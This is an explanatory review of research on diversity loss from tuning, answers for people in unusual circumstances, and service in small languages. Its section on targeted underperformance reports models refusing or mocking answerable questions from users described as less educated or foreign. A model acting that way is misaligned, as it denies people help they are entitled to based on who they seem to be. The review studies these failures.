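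On PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many backgrounds discussed contested subjects with chatbots, Think and Instruct each lost 78% of the base model's variety. The Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6 in both. Among the tasks without a single right answer, Think lost more only on one set of news summaries. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. By this measure, Think's answers to the same prompt still contradicted one another on balance, while Instruct's no longer did. Think may have kept some range of opinion despite its uniform phrasing, or it may just have been inconsistent, and the researchers could not tell which.

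Changing how the model is run did not generally restore variety. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell sharply on hard tasks, while average variety stayed low. On summaries of Reddit posts, however, switching off the reasoning raised the finished model's mean distance from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. This does not fit their conclusion that no task recovered. The summaries also became worse, with a model acting as judge preferring them to reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%.

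### Errors removed and good answers lost

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all sixteen answers and among only the correct ones. On the school mathematics problems, the mean distance between answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think among all answers, and from 0.135 to 0.050 among correct ones. The base model therefore reached the right result in more varied ways, and tuning removed many of these along with the mistakes.

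The researchers use "genuine narrowing" for the loss of variety that remained among correct answers. They put its share of the total loss at 83% for following instructions, 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of coding problems and under 10% for another. These percentages are rough. The published averages for the finished Think model imply higher shares in the same order, about 95% for instructions, 70% for mathematics and 65% for the first coding set.

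A person who wants only the result of a sum loses nothing when the model offers fewer ways to reach it. The instruction task is closer to office work, but answers to it counted as correct if they met formal requirements such as a word limit. A rambling or foolish text could pass, so some of the 83% may still be the removal of poor content. Questions like those in PRISM have no answer key, so the split cannot be calculated for them.

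### The Artificial Hivemind and its baseline

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured uniformity on a larger scale, both within models and between them. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times, at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

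The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers from all 25 models formed two visible groups when plotted in two dimensions. The larger group compared time to a river, and the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for randomly paired answers to different requests, but the paper now describes this as only a guide to the scale. Sharing a topic makes texts more similar, so any two sensible texts about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an advertisement for a phone case.

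In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how similar two answers to the same request were when they used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The answers came from 43 of the original study's models. Claude Fable 5 sorted answers by their main idea for 15 requests, and a clustering program grouped answers by their embeddings for 50. With Claude's sorting, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8. With the clustering program, the median was 0.72, and 32% exceeded 0.8.

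Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of all same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8, under a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is 3.1 times the 20% and 1.9 times the 32%. Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but that doesn't explain all of it. These ratios may understate the excess, because models also wrote the comparison pairs. If models share a style, it makes even their different ideas look alike, and pairs of human answers with different ideas might score below 0.7.

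The metaphors had one dominant answer and many rare ones. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models, and the river appeared in 80.5% of them. A sculptor appeared in 18.4% and the weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering more than one metaphor. In the answers from the original 43 models, the river appeared in 90% and weaving in 3%. So the description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers did concentrate on a single idea, and more strongly than two equal clusters would imply. Time was also a favourable example for showing this concentration, because its answers were among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tested.

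Most of the rare metaphors appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors. Those answers came mostly from 5 of the 15 models, so a user of one of the other ten might rarely see any metaphor except the river. Of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river.

Neither study can show how much of this is due to tuning. Jiang and colleagues left open whether the repetition comes from the first stage of training, from later tuning or from models learning from one another's output.

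### Comparing models with people

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do so may only be reflecting human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests. They suspected that most of the paid contributors had submitted text written by a language model, so they did not use the results.

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared matched samples of human and model responses. The tasks were thinking of uses for everyday objects, naming unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They split the human responses into two equal samples and took a sample of the same size from each model. They then measured what share of the first human sample had a close neighbour, by embedding distance, in the second human sample, and what share had one in the model's output. If two people suggest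 using a rope to lasso cattle and a model suggests it once, the model's answer counts as a match for both people's responses.

| Share of human responses covered | Uses for objects | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| By other people | 88.9% | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| By a model at temperature 1.0 | 49.5% | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| By a model at temperature 0.3 | 20.8% | 22.0% | 39.9% |

The model figures are averages over five tuned models. At the higher temperature, more than 90% of model responses on average still fell within the range of human ones, so the models covered less because their responses stayed near the middle of that range, not because they fell outside it. Compared with the second human sample, the models fell furthest behind on responses at the edge of the human range. When the output of several models was pooled, each added model increased coverage by less, and the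 whole pool still covered less than one human sample.

This is better evidence than the Hivemind figures that models' responses cover a narrower range than people's, though it comes from only five open models of modest size, none of them base models. Unusual responses can also come from people whose needs are typical. In the fan fiction, the passages that models missed more often had fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books, and the people who wrote them may have been quite ordinary.

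### When one answer covers several

All these scores compare separate answers, so a model that put every reasonable view into each reply would look as narrow as one that gave the same view every time. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this accounts for much of the apparent narrowing. They call it distributional pluralism when different views appear in different samples, and Overton pluralism when one answer presents the range of reasonable views.

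Lake and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 contested questions and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. On the contested questions, the base model usually said either yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides. The average answer grew from 37 words in the base model to 412 in the chat model, and the chat model's answers to the same question shared about twice as much vocabulary as the base model's. For each open-ended request, they drew five answers from the base model and asked GPT-4 how helpful each one was and whether the chat model's answer covered everything in it. Base answers with material missing from the chat answer were mostly rated unhelpful.

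For many official questions, this is what a good answer does. A model that stated both branches of the Guardian's Allowance rule in all sixteen replies would have almost no output diversity and still serve nearly everyone. The 78% loss on PRISM doesn't refute Lake and colleagues, because answers there averaged more than 700 words across the Olmo models, which is long enough to include several views.

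But their test was unlikely to detect the loss of a rare answer, because an answer that the base model gives 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of appearing in five samples. GPT-4 also judged which of the missing material was helpful, and it may rate an unusual view as unhelpful if that view was rare in its training data. For this reason, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated judges against human ones. An answer can also present both sides of a dispute while omitting a third position or an exception to the rule.

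Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured coverage with human judges in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. Their study included 1,208 people, representative of the United States, and covered 60 questions and eight models. On a scale where 1 means that a model's answers represent all the viewpoints, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. These scores don't show that tuning reduced coverage, and the Llama results suggest that a single answer from a base model would often do worse. Lake and colleagues seem to be right that each tuned answer contains more views, but one tuned answer still leaves out much of what people think.

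*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared model answers with the separate claims people had made in real discussions, and found that models covered fewer of those claims when given the user's opinion. The experiment did not test questions about entitlements, where the same tendency would be harmful. For example, a carer who writes "I know I can't claim because his father is alive" still needs the model to mention the exception to that rule.

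A longer list is not always better, either. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that a system can seem more pluralistic by adding views that nobody holds. In advice on benefits, a model could do the same by inventing an exception, which could lead someone to make a hopeless claim. When an agency asks a model for a one-word decision on eligibility, the reply has no room for a second possibility.

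### Common errors

Counting distinct word sequences instead of comparing meanings can reverse the result. On story prompts, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the mean distance between meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model told more similar stories in more varied language. Embeddings can also mislead. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of how widely the embeddings spread rose from 44 to 120, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. For a question about a benefit, it is safer to list the possible answers beforehand and count how often each appears.

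Without a human baseline, a study cannot show that a model's answers are narrower than those of the people whose work it would replace. The choice of people for the baseline also matters, because small samples often miss rare circumstances. A circumstance that affects 1% of the public will be missing from more than a third of random samples of 100, and a model could match such a sample perfectly without ever mentioning that circumstance. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests using separate reference answers for different groups, which would reveal such gaps. For advice on entitlements, the natural comparison is with experienced advisers, since most of the public doesn't know the exceptions.

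Low diversity does not prove poor service. On the school mathematics problems, Think lost 70% of the base model's variety, but its first-attempt accuracy rose from 56% to 93%. On PRISM, a model acting as judge preferred Think's answers to the base model's 94% of the time, although a judge biased toward typical answers might not notice the loss of less typical ones.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, gave the opposite result. Think lost 79% of the base model's variety, and its first-attempt accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6%. The base model gave at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 19.3% for Think. No model got more than about 12% right at the first attempt, so the scoring may have been too strict, perhaps more so for the tuned models' style of answer. Still, the familiar answers to these questions are wrong,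 and tuning removed some of the correct ones.

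## Testing whether people in unusual circumstances get worse answers

Pairs of questions that differ in only one fact can show whether a carer who cannot trace a child's father gets worse advice than other carers. The CitizenQuery benchmark has no such pairs and does not report results for unusual cases, so most of the evidence comes from smaller studies that each cover part of the problem.

### One question in four versions

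A tester can take a rule with an exception, such as the one for Guardian's Allowance, and write several versions of the same question. In each, a carer is bringing up a nephew whose mother is dead, meets all the other conditions, and asks whether they can claim. Only the information about the father changes.

| Version | What the carer writes about the father | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | He lives in Leeds | No |
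| Exception | Nobody has been able to trace him | Yes |
| Fact left out | Nothing | Ask about him, or explain both possibilities |
| Near miss | He has moved to Canada and still writes | No |

The test is designed to find any difference in accuracy between the standard and exception versions. The version with the fact left out shows whether the model requests that fact or assumes it, and the near miss detects a model that answers yes whenever a father is absent. The full set of questions also needs exceptions that take an entitlement away, because a model that tends to answer yes would otherwise appear to handle exceptions well.

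Suppose a model answers 92% of 400 standard questions correctly and 80% of 400 exception questions. The gap is 12 points. Treating the two sets as separate samples, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08/400 + 0.80 × 0.20/400) ≈ 0.047

or about 5 points either way. Counting results pair by pair can narrow this, because some rules are hard in every version and that shared difficulty cancels out. If the model got only the standard version right in 60 pairs and only the exception right in 12, the margin would be about 4 points.

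If exceptions make up 10% of the questions people really ask, a model that scores 92% on standard questions and 80% on exceptions scores 90.8% overall. A rival that scored 93% on standard questions and 72% on exceptions would score 90.9% overall. An agency comparing overall scores would choose the rival, which gives a wrong answer to 28% of the people whose cases are exceptions.

A random sample of real questions contains too few exceptions to measure the accuracy gap reliably. Among 400 questions, only about 40 would involve exceptions, and the margin of error on the gap would be about 13 points, which is wider than the gap itself. Testers have to collect exceptions deliberately, then weight the results by how often exceptions really occur to estimate overall accuracy. The question pairs should also cover many different rules, because rewordings of one rule mostly test the same knowledge.

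### When the question states the exception

Models can miss an exception that applies or grant one that doesn't. *ContextAdapt* (2026), a test of how models adapt to professional settings, counts both errors. Both were rare, but missed exceptions were more common. The model kept to the default rule in 3.5% of the relevant responses even though the conditions for a documented exception were met, and in 1.3% it applied an exception whose conditions were not met.

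Harder rules produced a larger gap, at least for a time. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave models the full text of a set of rules and asked whether particular applicants qualified. The leading models made no mistakes on 43 scenarios about the English-language requirement in British immigration law. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got seven wrong out of 68 scenarios under an invented law on certifying spacecraft, in which some exceptions had their own exceptions. Every error in that round of testing was a rejection of an applicant who qualified. The researchers ran each of the seven scenarios ten more times and got no correct answers.

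By April, the error rate on the spacecraft scenarios had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, although the model kept the same name and no change was announced. If an agency had tested the model in March, its result would have been out of date within weeks. Simpson and colleagues had an interest in finding failures, because they work at Aethis, a company whose own rule-checking software they compare favourably with the language models. They also published the scenarios and the evidence that many of the failures no longer occurred.

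A prompt intended to fix the March errors instructed the model to check each exemption independently. Wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly accepted 20 applicants, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. The reason for including near misses is that a test with only standard cases and genuine exceptions might not detect this kind of damage.

### What CitizenQuery-UK measured

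The CitizenQuery-UK benchmark is much closer to what people ask public bodies. Majithia and colleagues collected the text of 2,781 gov.uk pages and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and expected answers from them. To make the questions sound natural, they based the style on posts from public forums, mainly Reddit. Each question came with an invented persona, including an age group, level of education, income and region. The benchmark has 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on subjects from benefits to driving licences. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, twice.

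The researchers tested eleven models, all released before February 2026: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2, two Llama 3 models, Qwen3-32B and four ChatGPT models up to version 5.2. They gave some models, including all four ChatGPT models, a sample of 500 questions and gave the rest 7,355. Another model split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. Without worked examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average score and Kimi K2 the lowest.

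A model with a high median score can still give some very bad answers. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 out of 1 but an average of 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.33. A model that scored 0.96 on 85% of the questions and zero on the rest would have almost the same figures, though the actual scores surely varied more than that.

The Open Data Institute calls the models inconsistent in its summary of the results, but the variation is between answers to different questions, not between repeated answers to the same question. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, so a person who got a bad answer would probably get the same one if they asked the question again.

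The models almost never declined to answer, with refusal rates ranging from zero for Qwen3-32B to 1.37% for Kimi K2. The refusal detector wrongly flagged 0.67% of ordinary answers, so the true rate for most of the models may be close to zero. The institute argues that no advice is better than bad advice on such questions. That is reasonable where the model would otherwise guess, but a refusal leaves a person without help, so a fair test has to record who gets refused.

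Majithia and colleagues do not break their results down by persona or by whether the asker's circumstances were unusual. The personas would be a weak substitute for unusual circumstances, because they vary by age, schooling and income, which often make no difference to the rule being asked about. Some personas also do not fit the question, as in one published example where a person under 18 asks how to fund an employee's tax refund.

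The benchmark's design also makes it less likely to test exceptions. The instructions for writing questions allowed only "definite information" and excluded words such as "may" and "might", although whether someone qualifies often depends on a further fact. A claim in a model's answer counts as supported only if the expected answer contains it, so a model could lose marks for correctly mentioning an exception that the expected answer left out. The scheme for classifying replies has no category for clarifying questions. The Open Data Institute reported a failure to ask about a charity's legal form, which people noticed by reading the answers.

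*OpenGovCorpus*, an earlier version of the project that Majithia, Shinde and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2025, did look at whether answers suited the asker. It used about 7,500 pairs, and one of its graders compared each answer with the persona. The researchers found answers that did not fit the asker's persona or context and that similarity scores alone had missed. An answer about maternity grants in England shares almost every word with one about maternity grants in Scotland, so its similarity score will be high even if it is for the wrong country. The findings they highlight cover differences between models and the benefit of worked examples, but not differences between people in usual and unusual circumstances.

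A small American pilot comes closer to that comparison. Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes 30 questions about SNAP, the food benefit that more than 42 million Americans rely on, with answers drawn from federal regulations and official guidance. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally did well on questions about income limits and simple households. They did worse on questions about families whose members have different immigration statuses, refugees who have become permanent residents, and older people who are exempt from one work requirement but not another.

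This pattern would appear if people in unusual circumstances got worse answers, but the pilot is too small to measure the difference. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged about 40% without any policy documents, and with 30 questions the margin of error is around 18 points. The models are also small and now old. Congress had just rewritten the rules on work and immigration, so some of the unusual cases were hard because the law was new.

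### When only the description of the asker changes

In an exception pair, the person's facts change and the right answer changes with them. A different experiment keeps the question and the right answer fixed and changes only the information the model has about the person asking. If accuracy falls, some people are getting worse answers for reasons unrelated to the question.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara ran this experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and reported it in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). According to MIT News, they presented it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which date from 2023 and early 2024. The multiple-choice questions included 817 from TruthfulQA, about common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Before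 each question, they inserted a short biography that presented the asker as more or less educated, a native or non-native speaker of English, or from a particular country.

One part of the study used closely matched biographies that had the same hobbies and interests but differed in education and country. The table gives the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Description of the asker | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
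|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude 3 Opus was about 25 points less accurate for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one. The difference between the two Americans was only 2.4 points. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with these biographies, but with another set it fell by two to three points on science questions for less educated users from all three countries tested.

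Llama's accuracy fell by 21 points when the question followed a biography of a well-educated American, so much of its decline came from adding any biography at all. It even did better for the less educated American than for the more educated one. Comparing a disadvantaged user only with the no-biography baseline would wrongly attribute the whole decline to disadvantage. Comparing biographies with one another still shows a large gap for Claude.

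Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals, which the study did not count as correct. Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The rate was 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners, so the increase appeared only when users had both traits. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of questions from less educated foreign users.

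The model often refused questions it could answer correctly. One such user asked Claude on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs. Claude replied that the question was unrelated to fishing, cars and village life and suggested talking about something else, but it answered the same question correctly for everyone else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read through the refusals and judged 44% of those to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

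The biographies were crude. In one, a non-native speaker called Alexei says in broken English that he is from a "small village in Russia" and talks about his old car. Few people would begin a question about tax like this, and the researchers acknowledge that such caricatures may exaggerate the effect. The experiment also used questions about science and misconceptions, not entitlements. It is good evidence that a model can fail to give an answer it is able to give because of who seems to be asking, but its percentages are not estimates for any public service today.

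Later studies have had mixed results, and they are not replications of the original because they changed its design as well as the models. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) compared users who held a degree with users who had dropped out of high school on emotional reasoning tasks. It found no significant difference between them with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick or GPT-OSS 20B, and none by wealth or disability. The comparison used only ten basic profiles, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

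*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that students' income affected how all four models studied explained science and mathematics. GPT-4o mini's explanations for high-income Indian students were 0.43 of a school grade above those for low-income ones. Income is a poor reason to choose a simpler explanation, although a simpler explanation isn't necessarily worse and many public bodies would prefer it. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a model acting as judge rated the answers given to high-status users as somewhat more helpful, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

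How people signal who they are also affects the answers they get. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models from 2025, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia about race, religion, gender and politics. Refusals rose when users said they were Black, but fell almost to zero when the instruction was in a dialect. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found that 34 open models gave slightly worse help with writing when the request was in less fluent English.

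Together, these studies make it likely that some current models still adjust their answers to the user's apparent status. They give no reason to expect a gap of 25 points, and they do not show how accuracy on official questions varies with the asker for models released in late 2026. CitizenQuery-UK could help show this, because its published prompt template includes the asker's education, income and digital skills along with the question. But each persona has its own questions, so a fair comparison would require asking the model the same question under several personas.

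### Separating three causes

A wrong answer to someone in unusual circumstances can have at least three causes. The model may have filled in a fact that is true of the typical asker but not of this person. It may never have learned the rare rule. Or it may have learned the right answer but changed or withheld it because of a judgment about the user. Any of these could produce the same wrong reply, but each is sensitive to a different change in the question.

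| Change to the question | Cause, if the answer becomes right |
|---|---|
| State the deciding fact that the person left out | Assumed typical asker |
| Add the full official page on the benefit | Missing knowledge |
| Replace or remove details about the person that the rule ignores | Judgment about the user |

A tester can investigate why the model got 80 of 400 exception questions wrong even though the questions stated the deciding fact. The tester first adds the official page to all 400 questions. If the number of errors falls to 30, missing knowledge accounts for about 50 of the original errors. The tester then also removes irrelevant details about the asker. If the number stays near 30, judgment about the user explains few of these errors. Errors that remain after both changes are likely to be failures to apply a rule that the model can read, like those on the spacecraft scenarios. The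 tester should repeat all 400 questions, not only the 80 failures, because some answers change from run to run and a few failures would seem to be fixed by chance.

Adding the official page also signals to the model that an exception exists. Asking about the exception directly, without the page, helps to check whether the model had already learned it. If the model answers that a carer may qualify when nobody can trace the surviving parent, it had learned the rule but failed to use it. When adding the page, the tester should include all of it, with the general rule, because the sentence about the exception alone would give the answer away.

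An experiment with contracts suggests that models assume a typical case. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and models to work out what it had been. The models were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers and about half for members of the public. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract.

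Guessing from what is usual therefore works very well except in unusual cases. Even in those cases, the models did better than every group of people in the experiment, so having a person guess instead would not have helped. But a contract contains many clues to a missing term, while a two-line question about a benefit contains few, so a guess about the missing fact will probably depend even more on what is common. There is also evidence for this cause in recent models, from the conversations where lawyers found that chatbots as new as Claude Fable 5 had not collected the facts they needed.

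When a rule is new or seldom discussed, missing knowledge is the more likely cause of a worse answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models without letting them look anything up. Of the ten open questions on which they did worst, three asked which judge wrote a particular ruling, and four asked for the relevant article of a 2022 law on conciliation. The average score on the hardest was 0.04 out of 1. The other three depended on what a court had decided in a specific recent case.

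Although few claimants need a judge's name, many need a rule that changed last year or applies in only one region. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rarely documented facts, the same shortage of material leads to more errors for speakers of languages with little data. The Colombian results also show why a tester should record when each rule took effect. If a test's exceptions are mostly recent and its standard rules mostly old, a gap in accuracy between them may reflect only the rules' age.

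The MIT study has the clearest evidence that a model's judgment about the user affects its answers, because the question, the right answer and the model stayed the same. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and training may discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. The researchers did not test either idea, and they also mention bias in the text that models first learn from as a possible cause.

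All these studies examined finished models, so they can't show whether tuning created or widened a gap. A tester could check this directly by putting the same paired questions to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after preference tuning, with the deciding fact stated and the official page supplied. If accuracy held steady on standard questions but fell on exceptions, that would suggest preference tuning contributes to the worse service. If the gap existed before preference tuning and did not grow, it would have to come from an earlier stage of training.

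## Testing service in small languages, dialects and cultures

A carer who writes to a public body in Yoruba or Amharic may get a worse answer than one who writes in English, even when nothing about the case is unusual. Most of this gap seems to come from a shortage of text in the language, and mode-seeking probably explains little of it. Post-training usually improves a model's answers in small languages, though it can improve answers in standard English more. Mode-seeking is a more likely cause when the person writes in a large language but their dialect or local usage is less common.

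### Too little text

Basque ranks about fiftieth among languages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, and has roughly a thousandth as much text there as English. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, used Basque to study what a model most needs to work in a small language. They trained 17 versions of Llama 3.1 8B on different combinations of ordinary Basque text, English instructions and Basque instructions. They compared models using standard tests and 12,890 votes from about 1,680 Basque speakers.

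Training on ordinary Basque text improved accuracy most, by up to 12 percentage points when a model had no other Basque training. The gains were largest on questions about local knowledge. The table shows accuracy on two sets of questions in Basque, one about the world in general and one about the Basque Country. The versions with added text also received English instructions.

| Model | World | Basque Country |
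|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Basque text | 74.6% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with Basque text | 87.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 74.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.5% | 80.5% |

Further training on Basque text raised the larger Llama's score by 24 points on local questions and only 4 on the others. On local questions, the small model with this training also beat the large one without it. All these models date from 2024, but the pattern is what a simple shortage of Basque text would produce. The original models lacked many of the facts, and sampling more varied answers would not have supplied them.

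### More tokens for the same message

A tokenizer is the part of a language model that splits text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary from a large sample of text, mostly in English and other widely used languages, so it keeps common English words as single tokens but splits words in rarer languages into fragments.

In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) counted tokens in translations of the same sentences into 19 African languages. The table gives some results for GPT-5's tokenizer. The last column shows how many words fit into 128,000 tokens, a common limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

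| Language | Tokens per word | Ratio to English | Words in 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1 | 105,000 |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 1.35 | 78,000 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 1.85 | 57,000 |
| Bambara in Latin script | 2.41 | 1.98 | 53,000 |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 2.26 | 47,000 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 14,000 |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 10.86 | 8.92 | 12,000 |

The two Bambara rows suggest that a change of script alone can more than quadruple the token count. Companies charge by the token, and models write one token at a time, so an Amharic reply costs more and takes longer. A long case file may also exceed the model's length limit in Amharic when the English version would fit. The range in Europe is narrower. Somide reports that *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) found about 1.2 tokens per word in English and 3.1 in Greek and Maltese.

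These ratios compare tokens per word, so they overstate how many extra tokens some languages need. Amharic and Zulu, for example, often put into one word what English spreads over several. If an Amharic translation needed 25% fewer words than the English original, it would take about 5.5 times as many tokens, not 7.4. Google's Gemma 4 has a better tokenizer, which lowers the Amharic ratio to 2.47, though the ratio for N'Ko stays at 8.73.

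It is harder to establish whether the splitting also makes answers less accurate. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models on 16 African languages and found that accuracy tended to fall as tokens per word rose, by up to 18.5 points for each extra token. The link was statistically significant in only about half of the analyses. Languages that tokenizers split heavily also tend to have little training text, so the lack of text could cause both the splitting and the lower accuracy. A 2025 study by Ndomba and colleagues, cited by Somide, gives some evidence of a separate effect. It found that tokenizers made for particular languages could outperform multilingual ones on African-language tasks. Either way, the underlying cause is scarce training text. Mode-seeking plays no part, because the tokenizer splits a question before the model assigns any probabilities to answers.

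### Post-training mostly in English

Even languages with a fair amount of ordinary text can lack examples for post-training. Norwegian has about 5 million speakers and several base models, but *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) reports that the language has no hand-written set of instructions and answers. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), on a Finnish model, describes the same shortage of instruction and preference data for smaller languages. Developers then have to translate English examples, generate artificial ones, or hope that tuning in English carries over.

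Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, identified the languages in two datasets used for supervised fine-tuning. The Tülu 2 dataset was 87% English, and UltraChat was 99.9% English. Tülu 2 had 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and UltraChat had none. Tülu's developers had intended their dataset to be in English, and the text in other languages was included by accident, mostly in conversations that chatbot users had shared.

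Reward models are also weaker outside English. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested whether they could pick the better of two answers in 23 languages. On average, every model did worse than in English, by as much as 13%. *mR3* (2025) still described a gap and suggested that the cause was a scarcity of worked reasoning in small languages. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, beat the earlier ones on the multilingual test. Reward models have therefore improved outside English, but these results do not show that they now do as well as in English.

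Tuning can magnify errors caused by a lack of data in a language. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer before tuning, and the reward model's preference for the right answer in English is equivalent to a 60/40 vote. Tuning at β = 0.1 then raises the right answer's share to 98%. If a lack of Bengali data shifts the reward model's judgment of the same two answers to the equivalent of 45/55, the same tuning reduces the right answer's share to 12%.

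*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) examines another fault, the tendency of AI evaluators to change their scores with the language of the text. The test uses professional translations of the same questions and answers, so the content's quality stays fixed. This fault would mislead an agency that used an AI evaluator to compare its English and Bengali services. If lower-resource languages get higher scores, as the paper's title indicates, the agency could miss that its Bengali service was worse. A constant bonus for every answer in one language would not affect tuning, because tuning depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

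### What tuning changed for each language

Ryan and colleagues also compared models before and after tuning. They tested nine models with 7 billion parameters from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, including the base models, most of the versions after supervised fine-tuning, and four finished chat models.

On multiple-choice questions about a short passage, tuning improved results in most of the nine languages tested and never made them significantly worse. When the models had to find the answer in a paragraph, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr, whose fine-tuning data was almost entirely English, got significantly worse in six of the nine. Bengali was the only language in which all four chat models declined, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

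The near absence of Bengali from the tuning data is a plausible reason for the loss, but the researchers did not test this by adding Bengali examples. The pattern also does not look like ordinary mode-seeking, because there is no popular answer pulling the model away from the correct one. A model that picks the wrong words out of a paragraph has failed to understand or follow the request.

The results for varieties of English were less even. Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and another guesses it. The model read each transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to name the word. The base models got about 5 to 8% right for American, Nigerian and Indian players alike. The table shows how many percentage points supervised fine-tuning added to the accuracy of two models built on Mistral.

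| Fine-tuned model | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved results for everyone, but most for Americans, and the largest gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to 17.1. Preference tuning afterwards changed little. Supervised fine-tuning also caused most of the narrowing in the Olmo 3 Think line, so a developer who looks only at preference data may miss the stage with the largest effect.

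The experiment shows that the fine-tuned models served American speakers better in this task, but tuning may not have created the gap. The base model got 92% of the words wrong for everyone, so it had almost no room to do worse for Indian speakers. It may already have understood American players better, with the difference appearing only once fine-tuning had taught it to play the game. The conversations also came from different players, so some sets may have been harder than others.

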